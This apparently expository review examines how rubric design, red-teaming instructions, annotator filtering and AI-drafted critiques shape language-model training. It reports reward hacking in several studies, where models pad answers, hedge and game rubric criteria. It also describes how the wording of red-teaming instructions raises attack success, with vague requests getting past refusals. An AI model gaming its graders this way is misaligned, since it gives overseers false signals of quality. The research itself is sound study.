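The mix of criteria also depends on the question. *QUBRIC* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rewrote open-ended questions as specific scenarios and had the same model write rubrics for both versions. For example, a request to explain machine learning trading became a question about a trading model that did well in tests but lost money in live trading. Criteria requiring specific facts fell from 66.6% of the total to 37.7%, while those requiring steps of reasoning rose from 5.9% to 24.6%.

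A model trained on the original questions ended up writing answers 56% longer, with 114% more hedging language. On questions held back from training, it met more of the reasoning criteria but broke more rules about what an answer must not do. Zhang and colleagues point out that both kinds of criteria had similar weights, so the model could gain from elaborating even when this broke a rule.

The much shorter answers from the model trained on the rewritten questions are weak evidence about the rubrics. They grew from about 3,000 to 5,000 characters, which is proportionally at least as much as the longer answers grew. The rewriting method also added limits such as "Answer in 2–3 sentences" to the questions, and the weights were different.

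The same team's work on a shopping assistant comes closer to a direct test of penalties, because the team changed the criteria and measured how the faults changed. When they trained the assistant only on criteria written for each question, it became more helpful but invented product identifiers in 29.48% of cases, compared with 11.30% under an earlier reward. It also repeated product recommendations more often. They then added five criteria that targeted such faults in every answer and made up 30% of the reward. Invented identifiers fell to 7.67% and repeated recommendations fell from 13.16% to 1.56%, while average helpfulness fell slightly, from 69.72 to 68.83. These results come from a private benchmark of 200 queries.

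### Remedies compared

The table compares results with and without each remedy. Higher is better except in the last row, and the rows can't be compared with each other because the tests and graders differ.

| Remedy | Test | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping about half the criteria at each step | Science questions, 8B model | 50.4 | 57.4 |
| Dropping about half the criteria at each step | Hard HealthBench questions, 4B model | 23.2 | 26.2 |
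| Checking for evidence in the answer | Hard HealthBench questions, accuracy | 11.80 | 13.02 |
| Revising and reweighting the rubric | Hard HealthBench questions, accuracy | 9.85 | 13.02 |
| Adding criteria against known faults | Invented product identifiers | 29.48% | 7.67% |

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step, so that the model can't rely on any one of them. The remaining criteria are the same for every answer to a prompt, which keeps the comparison fair. Scores from a stronger judge still fell late in training, but by less than without dropout. On science questions, the 8B model's score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria removed, compared with 21.5 points without dropout. The peaks were similar, so a developer who stopped training at the peak would gain much less from dropout.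 Removing 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse results than removing none.

Repeated criteria weaken the method. If three criteria test for the same thing and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried removing similar criteria as a group, which raised scores further.

Dropout doesn't add penalties that a rubric lacks. Averaged over many steps, it reduces the influence of every criterion equally, so the padded answer in the worked example still scores higher. The stronger judge in these tests also used rubrics to score answers, so the results mostly concern verifier errors, and the tests could have missed faults that the rubrics left out.

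Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, use the term "vacuous credit" for cases where a judge marks a criterion as met although the required content is missing. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after getting a stent. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives, but the judge gives credit when the model says only that guidelines vary by region. To measure the problem, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit and had another model delete the content a criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. Some of the answers may never have contained the required content, since Fan and Yoon relied on the training judge to identify correct answers.

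To address this, they score each criterion three times: for whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is there, and whether evidence supports it. Only the lowest score counts. They also revise the rubric between stages of training. A model rewrites unclear criteria, and they accept a revision only if it keeps the original requirement and brings verdicts closer to a reference panel's. They give more weight to groups of criteria that the model being trained fails more often than average, but an optional criterion can never outweigh an essential one.

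The full method beat ordinary GRPO in every comparison, but some of its gains over other training methods were small. On one medical benchmark, it scored 76.80, while a competing method that didn't change the rubric scored 76.60. Fan and Yoon also trained each model only once.

A new model trained from the start on the final rubric scored 9.04 on hard HealthBench questions, lower than the 10.56 from ordinary training on the initial rubric and the 13.02 from the full method. Fan and Yoon suggest that criteria written for the mistakes a model makes late in training may suit it less well at the beginning. If so, a developer who reuses a polished rubric from another project can't expect the same benefit.

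Reweighting can also make results worse. Yang and colleagues tested a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the sampled answers differ most. Late in training, the model scored 27.0 on hard HealthBench questions with this method, compared with 28.2 with no remedy. They suspect the method put more pressure on the criteria the model was learning to game. Fan and Yoon based their weights on failures found in a separate round of grading, which may be why their version did better.

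### Giving faults enough weight

A simple check before training is to write a short, accurate answer and a padded one with an error, then score both with the rubric. If the padded answer wins, the weights are wrong. The penalty can also be too large. In the worked example, an empty answer earns *v* points for avoiding the false claim. If *v* is above 80, the empty answer beats the padded one, and a model might learn that saying little is the safest choice, much as Anthropic's early models became evasive. If *v* is between 30 and 80, the accurate answer ranks first, the padded one second and the empty one last. Instructions that cap every weight at 10 rule out a value in that range, unless they allow larger penalties or several separate ones.

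Several penalties can also solve the all-or-nothing problem. A rubric could have separate penalties for at least one, at least three and at least five false claims, so that the score drops further at each threshold. Nobody seems to have tested this in training, and it needs a verifier that can recognise false claims. Where the writer can predict a mistake, it's better to name it. "Says that the patient can stop the antidepressant at once" is much easier to check than "gives unsafe advice". Zhang and colleagues found that judges agreed more on criteria that contained the knowledge needed to grade them, although they had only 59 examples of criteria that didn't.

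The instructions should also tell writers not to repeat a positive criterion as a negative one. If an omission is serious, they can give the positive criterion more weight. Negative criteria then cover only what an answer shouldn't contain, which makes it easier to see how much of the rubric is about faults.

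## Instructing red-teamers

Rubric writers can only penalise mistakes they foresee, and developers use red-teaming partly to find the others. But red-teamers also work from instructions, so the author of those instructions influences which harms they try to elicit.

### From a harmful reply to training data

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt et al., 2022) describes how 324 crowdworkers attacked Anthropic's assistants in conversation. After each message, the worker chose the more harmful of two replies, and the conversation continued from that reply. Anthropic used these comparisons to train the reward model for its assistants. A companion paper, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), reports 42,000 comparisons in the main red-teaming dataset.

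A reward model of this kind learns from the differences between paired replies. Suppose a worker is trying to provoke an insult, and both replies contain the same false claim about a vaccine. The worker picks the ruder reply, and the reward model learns nothing about the claim from that pair. If no worker ever brings up vaccines, the model has no pairs from which to learn that such claims are bad. It may still score them low, since a model that has seen many kinds of harm can generalise to others, but the developer can't count on that. Anthropic used red-teaming to measure safety as well as to improve it, so its measurements also left out any harm that the attacks didn't cover.

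Telling workers to pick the more harmful reply let them trick the models as thoroughly as possible, which is useful for finding out how badly a conversation can go, but it also kept steering conversations in a harmful direction. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* suggests that this made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. One plausible reason is that the data contained few conversations in which the assistant handled a bad request well and then carried on. The paper advises other developers to have people mostly choose the better reply.

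### Anthropic's open request

Anthropic told the workers that their goal was to "make the AI behave badly". It gave them four example topics but encouraged them to make up their own, be creative, and not settle for obvious profanity. The team deliberately left "harmful" undefined. The team collected 38,961 attacks in all.

Reviewers later read a sample of 1,000 attacks and gave each up to two of 20 topic tags. The most common tags were discrimination, hate speech, violence, unethical behaviour such as lying, and bullying. "Other" was also common, so Ganguli and colleagues conclude that a fixed set of tags is unlikely to cover everything. The tags are also little help in finding kinds of attack that no worker tried.

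Ganguli and colleagues noticed one such gap. The models' training data included some computer code, but no worker tried to misuse the models' ability to write code. The team say they could have mentioned such attacks in the instructions, but preferred to be less prescriptive to encourage creativity. Anthropic's own staff also found a type of successful attack that doesn't appear in the data. So open-ended instructions can leave large gaps even after almost 39,000 attempts.

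The wording was only part of the reason. About 50 workers made roughly 80% of the attacks, so the data mostly reflect what those people thought of. Most workers earned a fixed amount per set of five conversations, and some reused one sentence pattern with a few words changed. Asking for creativity probably has little effect when workers can earn more by repeating themselves.

### One rule at a time

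DeepMind took a more targeted approach with Sparrow, a dialogue model that Glaese and colleagues describe in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022). They gave each participant one stated rule and asked them to make Sparrow break it. Raters judged each rule separately, and the researchers used these judgments to train a reward model to recognise violations. With this method, a developer can make sure that participants make enough attempts to break even an unexciting rule.

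After training, Sparrow still broke a rule 8% of the time when participants tried to trick it, according to Google DeepMind (2022). The original model broke rules about three times as often. This improvement is large, but it applies only to harms that the rules cover.

Sparrow is the clearest case here of a harm that went uncorrected. After training, it showed more distributional bias, a tendency to favour some groups over others across many answers. The rules did not cover this bias, and a participant checking one conversation against one rule could hardly notice it. The result shows that training against listed harms can leave another harm worse than before, though it doesn't prove that a rule would have prevented the increase.

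### Instructions generated from parts

*STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind project, generated separate instructions for every conversation. A program filled in a template with a rule to break, a level of pressure (low, medium or high) and a use case, such as looking for information. For the rules on hate speech and stereotypes, it also named a demographic group by race, gender or both. Red-teamers chose their own topic but had to commit to it before starting. In January 2024, 225 of them produced 8,360 conversations.

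The team compared these with Anthropic's 2022 data and with a public contest at the hacker convention DEF CON in 2023, both of which had more open instructions. They also included conversations that real users had flagged for undesired behaviour. They took up to 4,000 conversations from each source and used an algorithm to sort them by similarity into 20 clusters. The table shows the share of each source's conversations in six of the clusters, calculated from the published counts.

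| Cluster | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias | 3.7% | 1.2% | 25.5% | 2.1% |
| Racism | 2.0% | 2.1% | 16.2% | 1.7% |
| Medical and wellness | 3.7% | 3.8% | 14.2% | 3.9% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Personal and financial data | 3.2% | 12.7% | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |

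Weidinger and colleagues conclude that open instructions don't produce broader coverage than structured ones, and that STAR gives more control over where conversations cluster. The counts support both claims. Unlike the Anthropic and DEF CON conversations, STAR's cluster where the instructions sent people, but they aren't spread more evenly overall. STAR's three largest clusters contain 56% of its conversations, compared with 52% for Anthropic and 43% for DEF CON.

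That may be partly true of Anthropic's as well. One of Anthropic's four example topics was asking for help with something illegal, although Weidinger and colleagues treat malicious use as an area Anthropic had not singled out. Help with malicious acts then became the largest Anthropic cluster. This could be instruction bias of the kind Parmar and colleagues found in benchmark questions, but many people would surely have asked for such help without the example.

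The last column is the most worrying for all three projects. Almost a third of the conversations that users flagged were about advice and recommendations, but hardly any red-teamers tested that area. Some of this gap is harmless, since users may flag a reply because it is useless, and some users had features that STAR's red-teamers lacked, such as document upload. But flattering or manipulative answers, like the one to the nurse who wanted to open a bakery, would also turn up in conversations about advice.

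STAR spread attacks fairly evenly within its target area, except for a few groups, such as non-binary people, for which the team couldn't recruit enough participants. Because the program assigned groups at random, the team could also compare how the model treated them. The team found that the model reproduced stereotypes more readily about women of colour than about white men, and that race and gender considered separately did not fully explain the pattern. If an open request had let people choose which groups to ask about, the difference could have reflected their choices.

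None of this was a controlled comparison of instructions, as the team acknowledges. The projects used different models and people, and ran in different years.

### Forty-five versions of the instructions

Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) come closer to a controlled test in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*. They first reviewed 228 earlier works, 38 with human red-teamers and 190 with automated ones, and found that the instructions vary on thirteen dimensions. Five mainly concern the content of the text: how specific the risk is, the length, examples, definitions of harm, and rules about what red-teamers may do. The other eight are the red-teamers' expertise, their role, the system under attack, the criteria for success, the required format, limits on time or attempts, whether people work simultaneously, and incentives.

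The experiment used instructions that five organisations had written for people: Anthropic's 2022 request and others from Meta, the Korean university KAIST, the security company Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute. A language model rewrote each one for three risk domains (loss of autonomy, physical harm and psychological harm) at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. The same model then acted as the red-teamer and wrote 100 attacks from each version, which the researchers ran against five target models. Of the 22,500 attempts, 20,812 were valid. Another model scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

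| Instructions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Broad risk domain | 0.183 |
| Narrower type of risk | 0.161 |
| One specific harm | 0.173 |
| Short | 0.180 |
| Medium length | 0.149 |
| Long | 0.192 |
| With examples | 0.217 |
| Without examples | 0.144 |
| With definitions of harm | 0.151 |
| Without definitions of harm | 0.187 |

The averages for specificity hide opposite patterns across types of harm. For loss of autonomy, success fell from 0.192 with the broad wording to 0.153 with a specific harm, and for physical harm it fell from 0.146 to 0.125. For psychological harm, it fell from 0.207 to 0.160 and then rose to 0.227. On GLM-5.2, the most heavily guarded of the five targets, the broad wording for physical harm succeeded 13.9% of the time and the specific wording 5.3%. Feffer and colleagues think that naming a severe harm triggered refusals from GLM-5.2, while vaguer requests got through.

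They also estimated how much each choice affects the odds of success, defined as *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) for a success rate *p*. A typical change of risk domain multiplied the odds by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model by about 1.31. These changes would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively. On these figures, the risk domain given in the instructions matters nearly as much as the target model.

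### AI red-teamers and borrowed templates

How the effect of the instructions compares with that of the target model depends heavily on which models are in the study. The original five all had openly available weights, and several were small. Adding a leading proprietary model as a sixth target raised the typical effect of changing the model from 1.31-fold to about 5.7-fold. Instructions can still raise or lower the success rate against a strong model, but by much less than the choice of model does.

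The results for examples and definitions are less certain than those for risk domain and specificity, because the team varied only the latter two systematically. Examples and definitions came with the original templates. Only Anthropic's and the UK institute's templates had examples, and only Meta's and the UK institute's had definitions. If every template contributed about the same number of attempts, the published averages imply that Anthropic's template succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than Meta's. But the two differ in many other ways. For instance, Meta's limits messages to 30 words and asks mainly for offensive language. Anthropic's examples are also only suggested topics, which may work differently from a complete sample attack.

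The same weakness appeared when Feffer and colleagues repeated the experiment with a stronger AI red-teamer. The effects of examples and definitions were no longer statistically significant unless the analysis stopped controlling for other differences between templates. The team reasonably points out that five templates are too few to separate these effects. But removing the control doesn't separate them either, because the analysis then attributes the effects of those other differences to the examples and definitions. The dip for medium-length instructions remained with the stronger red-teamer, but it was not significant when the team analysed the proprietary target on its own.

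It is also unclear how a definition would lower the success rate. It might narrow the red-teamer's attention to the cases it describes. Or an AI red-teamer might copy the definition's explicit wording into the attack, so that the target detects the danger and refuses. Feffer and colleagues suggest an explanation closer to this second one. A person who had read the same definition could easily phrase the attack differently. Counting refusals and checking whether the attacks became less varied could help tell the explanations apart. Until someone does this with people, the result is a poor reason to remove definitions from instructions for human red-teamers.

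A high success rate doesn't mean wide coverage. If a hundred attacks all succeed by exposing the same weakness, the rate is 100%, but if only ten of a hundred succeed and each exposes a different weakness, the rate is 10%. Examples could raise the rate because the red-teamer imitates them. Nobody in this study trained a model on the results, so it measures what instructions help red-teamers find, not what a model would learn from those findings.

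### Choosing and disclosing the instructions

Open and targeted instructions work best together, as Ganguli and colleagues also suggest. A developer could start with an open round, using people who haven't seen the list of rules, and add the new harms they find to the list. Complaints from real users are another source, and the STAR comparison suggests they would add a good deal. The developer can then use targeted rounds to make sure every rule gets enough attempts. Some open work should continue after that, because a new model may fail in ways the old one didn't. Specialists may also need more freedom than a template allows, and Weidinger and colleagues suggest giving them the generated instructions as a starting point.

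Giving red-teamers examples makes more sense when the aim is to collect many cases of a known harm, such as to train a reward model to recognise it. When the aim is to find new harms, it seems safer to leave examples out or give each person different ones. People judging whether an attack succeeded need a definition of the harm, since they disagree a lot even with instructions. An AI red-teamer may do better with a plain description of the goal. Paying by the hour, as STAR did, removes one reason to repeat an easy attack.

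Outsiders can't interpret red-teaming results, such as a success rate, without knowing the instructions, as Feffer and colleagues argue. Some teams publish their instructions in full, others withhold them to prevent misuse, and some reports mention red-teaming without describing the instructions. Anthropic released its instructions and attack data in 2022, while the STAR team published sample instructions but not the full safety policy. Ganguli and colleagues note that most organisations have strong incentives not to share red-teaming findings, partly because the findings can be embarrassing. If the exact wording of the instructions is too risky to release, developers can at least describe it on each of the thirteen dimensions.

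Published red-teaming reports should include the number of attempts red-teamers made at each harm, counting the failures. If 300 independent attempts at one harm all fail, the success rate for attempts of that kind is probably below 1%. But if a report lists only successes, readers can't tell whether all the attempts failed or nobody tried.

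## Reviewing, filtering and AI-drafting critiques

Developers rarely train on every critique they collect. They choose who may annotate, discard comments that look wrong, and drop answers that annotators disagree on too much. These steps enforce the guideline, and they can change which defects the model learns about even if the guideline stays the same.

### From five comments to three

For HelpSteer3, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA assigned three to five annotators to each answer, then kept the three comments whose helpfulness grades agreed most. If those three grades still differed widely, such as one "perfectly" and one "slightly" helpful, the team dropped the example.

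The team filtered the editing data further. They did not send editors any answers that most annotators had graded perfectly helpful or not helpful at all. They also used another model to check each comment against the editor's summary of the changes, and removed comments the editor seemed to have ignored. An editor who disagreed with a complaint could therefore remove it from the training data by not acting on it.

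The team also filtered the trained feedback model's comments with a keyword ranking, which chose among up to 64 comments per answer by counting five words: "however", "improve", "lack", "benefit" and "but". This ranking probably favours polite requests for more material over plain statements of error. For example, "Clear, but it could benefit from more examples to improve readability" contains three of the words, while "The dose is ten times too high" contains none.

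Wang and colleagues also used the full system, with its top-ranked comments, to produce training data for three models. After training, the average answer from one of them, Llama 3.3 70B, grew from 1,828 to 2,838 characters, and its score on the Arena Hard benchmark rose from 62.4 to 88.8. The team didn't test training data produced without the ranking, and the data started from another model's drafts, so it's unknown how much the ranking contributed to either change.

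### One annotator in five

Suppose five annotators read the answer that pressured a nurse to resign and open a bakery. Four grade it perfectly helpful and praise its accurate figures. The fifth objects to the pressure and grades it slightly helpful. HelpSteer3's rule keeps three of the four matching comments and drops the objection. No editor sees the answer, because most annotators called it perfect, so the feedback model trains on three comments that praise a manipulative answer.

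The size of this effect depends on how many people notice the problem. Suppose each annotator notices it with probability *p*, independently of the others, and everyone who notices gives the lower grade. The objection survives only if at least three of the five notice, which has a probability of

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

| Chance that one annotator notices | At least one of five notices | The objection survives the filter |
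|---|---|---|
| 20% | 67% | 6% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% |
| 80% | Over 99% | 94% |

If only 20% of people notice a defect, five annotators with a filter would preserve the objection less often than one annotator without a filter.

The same arithmetic is also a good argument for filtering. If 20% is instead the chance that an annotator misreads the answer in a particular way, that misreading passes the filter only 6% of the time. The filter removes rare mistakes and rare discoveries at the same rate, so whether it helps depends on which is more common among outliers.

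### Are outliers usually mistakes?

Wang and colleagues inspected early comments and concluded that outliers, such as one "slightly" against four "perfectly", tended to be mistaken. They didn't publish a count, but working conditions make the conclusion believable. The union AWU-CWA and the group TechEquity surveyed 160 US data workers for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. More than half of those who had a set time for each task felt it was often too short to do the work accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly got tasks they weren't adequately trained for. Rushed annotators misread things, but they also skip checks, and if most of them skip the same check, the majority will agree that nothing is wrong.

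Spammers, who answer without doing the task, are the easiest outliers to justify removing. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, tested three common filters on two datasets that still contained known spammers. In one, 19 of the 123 people who rated 350 items for harmful language were spammers. The filters worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2–4% of annotators. In the other dataset, a survey of crowdworkers, no filter separated spammers from honest annotators more accurately than simply keeping everyone. Once the filters removed more than about 5% of annotators, the average rating drifted away from that of the honest annotators.

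The filters failed because they were built on the assumption that spammers answer at random. Most spammers looked just like honest annotators, and the recognisable ones tended to repeat one answer. Someone who always clicks the most common answer agrees with other people more often than an honest person with unusual opinions does. The study covered ratings, not critiques, but an annotator who calls every answer "mostly helpful" would probably do well under HelpSteer3's rule too.

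### Screening people before they start

For InstructGPT, OpenAI tested how often candidates agreed with its researchers on which texts were sensitive and how to rank answers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement on both tests. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* lists two further criteria. Candidates wrote replies to sensitive prompts, which the researchers scored, with a soft cutoff of 6 out of 7. Candidates also said for which topics or cultural groups they could identify sensitive speech, because OpenAI wanted a team that could cover a broad range.

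The agreement tests and the last criterion can conflict. Recognising an insult that the researchers missed lowers a candidate's agreement with them as much as missing one they caught. That is acceptable if annotators are meant to apply the researchers' judgment, but not if they are meant to add to it.

The 75% cutoff was also quite high. In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), researchers comparing summaries agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The tasks differ, but some of those researchers might have struggled to reach 75% agreement with their colleagues. In that project, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, while leaving out workers with poorer agreement "did not help". Outsiders can't check whether OpenAI later changed its approach. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how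 developers document their methods, found no further information on annotator selection for GPT-4 and follow-up work.

### Agreement is not validity

A shared rule can produce agreement, just as a shared list of issue types can. In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) had pairs of researchers start from the same one-sentence definitions and develop guidelines for rating chatbot replies. Two of the pairs rated 50 replies at a time, discussed their differences and made rules for difficult cases until they averaged at least 0.7 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect.

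Both pairs succeeded, but they used different rules. One judged a reply's information content by how specific it was, and the other by its length and factual correctness, so a short, precise reply could do well under the first rule and badly under the second. Agreement within each pair was high and did not reveal this difference, but agreement between the pairs was lower.

Lee and colleagues then hired crowdworkers to apply the guidelines, and kept only those whose trial ratings agreed with the researchers' at a kappa above 0.7. In the main task, agreement among workers who used the same guideline ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 across these two pairs, depending on the guideline and the quality being rated. So passing an agreement test at the start doesn't guarantee agreement later.

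Disagreement also depends on the form annotators fill in. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tried to separate the effects of the items, the annotators and the task format. They had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs of AI answers, both by rating each answer from 1 to 5 and by choosing the better one and saying how much better it was. The same two students judged each pair in both formats.

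Overall agreement was similar in the two formats, but the students disagreed about different items in each. The overlap between the strongly disputed items was only 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. With two annotators per item, a single slip can make an item look disputed, which would lower the overlap. Still, a developer who drops disputed answers as inherently ambiguous may well be dropping answers that annotators would not have disputed in another format.

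Dropping disputed items also makes the remaining data look better. When Dsouza and Kovatchev left out the strongly disputed items, about a tenth of the total, kappa rose from 0.48 to 0.70 for ratings and from 0.43 to 0.72 for preferences, although nobody had judged anything more carefully. The same caution applies to *Omni-Reward* (2025), whose annotators wrote their own criteria for judging AI outputs. The team removed 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because annotators couldn't agree. *Omni-Reward* reports an agreement of 0.701 on a similar measure. If that figure covers only the samples that remained, it partly reflects the filtering.

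Annotators can agree because a question has a clear answer, so *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on annotation, goes too far when it argues that high agreement scores require eliminating divergent annotators or labels. In the CriticGPT project, McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed much more about whether a critique mentioned a known bug than about whether it contained nitpicks. They also suspected that low agreement was why critics trained without planted bugs performed worse. Giving annotators something definite to check is a better way to raise agreement than removing those who disagree.

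### Removing inconsistent annotators

Another filter checks whether each annotator rates consistently. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found people who gave very different scores to the same or nearly the same text, which is hard to defend as a minority opinion. One rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two differently worded requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

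To study the consequences, the team used PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. They calculated an inconsistency ratio for each annotator and each theme, such as privacy:

variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme ÷ expected variance for random sets of the same annotator's ratings

A ratio near 1 means the annotator's ratings vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. Annotators with below-median ratios rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the others did. Removing inconsistent annotators therefore raises the harm ratings as well as reducing noise. Ghafouri and colleagues report that this filter flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

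That figure may be too high. In the detailed results, the team repeatedly drew five annotators and took a majority vote. Compared with drawing from everyone, the majority vote flipped on 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half and on 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The total, 28, is 18.6% of about 150 prompts, so the figure may combine the two counts. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the vote on about 11% of prompts.

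The ratio can also penalise careful judgment. An annotator who gives 10 to a question about protecting a phone and 90 to a question about spying on someone else's looks inconsistent, while one who rates every privacy prompt at 80 looks consistent, even though the two phone prompts deserve different ratings. Some of the people this filter removes may be paying more attention to the details of a request. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators this way would improve a reward model.

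### When AI writes the first draft

In some of the CriticGPT experiments, contractors started with a critique the model had written. They commonly kept its comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often reworded them or added their own. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python.

The deletions were useful. Critiques that contractors wrote with CriticGPT contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's own, and caught about as many real bugs. But deleting comments can't fill gaps in the draft, and one version of CriticGPT had learned to omit many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. If reviewers seldom add comments, those errors will tend to go unreported. McAleese and colleagues acknowledge that critics can remove some human biases but may introduce new, consistent ones, which could make training worse.

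Their study of "flawless" ChatGPT answers leaves it unclear how much a critique sways the person reading it. Reviewers who saw a critique downgraded 24% of answers, and second annotators who saw none downgraded 6%, but the two groups judged different sets of answers because the reviewers saw only those the critic had objected to.

Suppose a second reader working alone would downgrade 60 of 1,000 "flawless" answers. If the critic objects to 250 answers, including all 60, that reader would downgrade 24% of the flagged answers without seeing any critiques, and the whole gap would come from the critic's choice of answers. If the critic instead chose at random, the reader would downgrade only 6% of the flagged answers, and the whole gap would come from showing the critiques, which might point out real flaws or persuade reviewers of false ones. Both effects probably contribute, and randomly hiding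 the critique for half of the flagged answers would show how much of the gap comes from each.

### Undisclosed AI drafting

When OpenAI's contractors edited drafts they knew CriticGPT had written, the researchers could count the changes. Researchers can't do that when annotators use AI secretly. In September, Cox (2026) reported in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for doing so. One contractor said they saw it "all the time". Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said that its contracts prohibit the practice and that it immediately removes anyone it catches. Wang and colleagues also banned annotators from using language models for HelpSteer3, and their vendors took steps to enforce the ban. None of this shows what share of critiques AI wrote.

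According to an internal document that Cox obtained, people who check other contractors' work for AI use may not use AI detectors, because these are unreliable. They must judge "the overall pattern, not one clue", and may not tell contractors why they suspect AI. Typical signs include repetitive words, certain punctuation and very fast work. Keeping the reasons secret makes it harder for contractors to hide AI use, but also to contest a false accusation. People writing in a second language may be at particular risk, because they have more reason to use a translation tool.

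An AI-drafted critique can be as good as a human-written one, or better. CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than the contractors did, and current models are much stronger. But an AI-drafted critique loses its value as independent human evidence. If a contractor pastes in a model's opinion, the developer may be training a model on the views of a similar model while believing that a person has checked them.

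Agreement filters can make this worse. In Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, small language models mostly agreed with one another more than people did. Suppose three of the nurse's five annotators secretly use the same assistant, and it misses the pressure to resign. Their grades match, so the filter keeps their comments and discards the two written by people, even if both people noticed the problem. One model's judgment would then appear in the dataset as three independent human judgments.

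### Keeping unusual critiques

Having someone check an outlying critique is safer than deleting it automatically. The reviewer can judge whether the complaint is true of the answer separately from whether the grade was reasonable. Checking one complaint is quicker than reviewing the answer from scratch, and it would catch both the misreading and the real defect in the five-annotator example. Developers can also plant known flaws in answers and count how many correct reports of them the filter removes.

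They should publish agreement scores from before and after filtering, and keep the comments they remove. Fleisig and colleagues found that only two of the 22 datasets they considered had enough annotators per item and still included known spammers, partly because researchers often lose or discard such data. However, keeping everyone's judgments doesn't fully protect unusual opinions. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) reports that models built to predict individual annotators still do better for those who agree with the others, and finds no significant benefit from more training examples per person.

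If a project allows AI-drafted critiques, annotators can write down the most serious problem they see before the draft appears. The form can then record which comments came from the model and what the annotator did with each. Omitting the draft from a random share of tasks would show which kinds of complaint people stop making when a model writes first.

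## Testing what a model learned from a guideline

Wording, length rules, issue lists and filters all change which defects reach the training data. The direct way to test whether they also change the trained model is to swap one guideline for another and keep everything else the same. No one appears to have published a complete experiment of this kind for critiques of AI answers. Feffer and colleagues, for example, varied red-teaming instructions systematically but trained no model on the attacks.

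### The guideline-swap experiment

Suppose a developer wants to compare the effects of a guideline that names false claims with those of one that names missing caveats. The developer first chooses one set of answers for both groups of annotators. The set has to contain both defects, along with some that neither guideline will mention, such as the pressure on the nurse to resign. If none of the answers is manipulative, the experiment can't reveal anything about manipulation.

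Next, the developer writes two guidelines that differ only in the defect they name, and assigns annotators to them at random. Using one guideline in March and the other in April isn't enough, because the annotators may also change between months. Both groups get the same pay, form and length rule, and their critiques go through the same filters.

The developer then trains identical copies of a model on each group's data and compares the results in three ways:

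- **Critiques.** Each critic model comments on new answers with known defects.
- **Scores.** Each reward model scores pairs of answers that differ in a single defect, and the developer records how much that defect lowers the score.
- **Behaviour.** An answering model trains against each reward model, and people who have seen neither guideline count the defects in its replies to new prompts.

If one model makes fewer false claims and the other omits fewer caveats, the guidelines changed behaviour, but perhaps only on the defects they named. The unnamed defects are more informative. If the model from the false-claims group also pressures users less, it may have learned something broader, such as not misleading people. If it pressures them more, naming one defect may have drawn attention away from another. A third group, whose guideline names no defect, would help confirm that.

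The extra sentence about code comments in HelpSteer3 would be a good one to swap first, because it is short and its suspected effect is easy to count.

### How many answers and annotators

Suppose annotators report a defect in 20% of the answers that have it under one guideline, and in 30% under the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm, each group needs

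*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7) ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 290

independent answers, each judged once. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. The middle bracket reflects how much yes-or-no reports vary by luck. Smaller differences need far more data: telling 20% from 25% takes about 1,090 answers per group.

All 290 answers must contain the defect. If only one answer in ten does, the developer must either collect 2,900 answers or insert the defect deliberately.

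The formula also assumes that the judgments are independent, which they aren't if each annotator judges many answers, because a strict annotator tends to be strict every time. The standard correction multiplies *n* by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per annotator and ρ is the correlation between judgments by the same person. If ρ is 0.1 and each annotator judges 20 answers, the factor is 2.9, so each group needs about 840 judgments from 42 people. At 50 answers each, the factor is 5.9, and each group needs about 1,710 judgments from 35 people. It is usually better to recruit a few more annotators and give each one fewer answers, since this requires far fewer judgments in total.

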